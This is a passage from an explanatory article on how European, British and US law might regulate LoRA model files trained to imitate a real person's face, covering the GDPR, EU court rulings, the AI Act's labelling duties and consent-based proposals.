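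The GDPR may also apply to the weights. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national privacy regulators, said in a December 2024 opinion that a model designed to reproduce personal data can't count as anonymous, and gave as an example a model fine-tuned to imitate someone's voice. The same reasoning should apply to a LoRA trained to reproduce a face. The actor or the teacher could then ask the maker to erase the file, though an anonymous maker might ignore the request. Regulators could also impose fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover. National exceptions for journalism and art might protect a satirist.

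A December 2025 judgment by the EU's highest court may put more pressure on hosts. Someone had used a woman's photographs in a false advertisement on a Romanian marketplace, presenting her as offering sexual services. The court held that the marketplace had to identify advertisements with such sensitive data before publishing them, and refuse them unless the advertiser was the person depicted or could show that person's explicit consent. Regulators could apply the same reasoning to a LoRA advertised for making nudes of a named person. It would be harder to apply to the actor's LoRA, because that file reveals nothing about the actor's sex life.

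The GDPR also restricts the safeguards a host can use. Face vectors that identify people are sensitive data too, so a host that screens uploads against a database of faces needs explicit consent or one of the few other legal grounds for processing such data.

In 2025, Denmark's government drafted a bill that would give people a more direct right to demand the removal of realistic digital imitations of their face or voice that others publish without consent, with exceptions for satire and parody. The actor could use this right against the sample portraits, but it is less clear whether a file of weights is itself an imitation.

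The AI Act's labeling duty also covers clothed pictures. Providers must mark generated images in a software-readable form. William Fry says this duty starts on 2 August 2026 for new systems and 2 December 2026 for older ones, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover. Deployers have had to disclose deepfakes since August 2026. A label can protect viewers from a false picture of the actor endorsing a product, but it gives the actor no say over the LoRA. Someone who uses an open model privately is exempt from the duty to disclose.

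### Regulating the file or the pictures

One argument for regulating the file is that removing it early can prevent many images that its subject would otherwise have to find and report. An average "Celebrity" model on Civitai has been downloaded 433 times. If 433 people each posted ten different nudes made with it, the person depicted would have to report 4,330 pictures. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, gave a similar reason for the EU's ban, saying that removal after the harm is done is "not nearly enough".

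However, unlike a nude made without consent, a file can have lawful uses, such as satire. Britain and the EU try to protect these uses by taking purpose or safeguards into account. The EU ban also does not cover cartoonish pictures or any picture that shows no intimate parts or sexual activity.

But makers may be able to avoid a test based on purpose by not stating one. In England, someone who labels a LoRA as pornographic risks prison, but probably wouldn't if they uploaded an equally capable file with clothed samples. After a few prosecutions, most makers would presumably choose neutral names. The law would then do some good by removing the most obvious advertising for such tools, but it wouldn't remove the actor's LoRA.

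Alexandersson warns that companies facing very large fines will block too much. He also fears that governments will later use the same controls against other content, and that people will turn to less restricted models from anonymous developers abroad. The first concern is plausible, given how broad Civitai's own ban was. A move abroad would make the files harder to stop, but lawful hosts would no longer help strangers find them.

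The British offense is a particular risk for researchers, because testing a detector for sexual LoRAs may require making some, and making one can be a crime. The act has a defense for work to prevent or detect crime, which should cover a well-documented safety project, but the researcher has to prove that it applies. The intelligence services and the communications regulator have specific defenses, but universities do not. The EU's regulation is less restrictive because it lets providers develop a capability and restricts only what they release or what deployers use it for. Using synthetic faces or consenting volunteers would also reduce the legal risk.

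A law could require anyone who publicly distributes a model of an identifiable person to have that person's consent, whatever the samples show. This would avoid most arguments about purpose without restricting private self-portraits. Tennessee's law comes close to this, and it is the only one of these laws that clearly covers the actor's LoRA. Satire would need a firm exception, and lawmakers would have to decide whether a satirist may share the LoRA or only the finished pictures. Allowing only the pictures would protect the actor better but make satire harder to produce.
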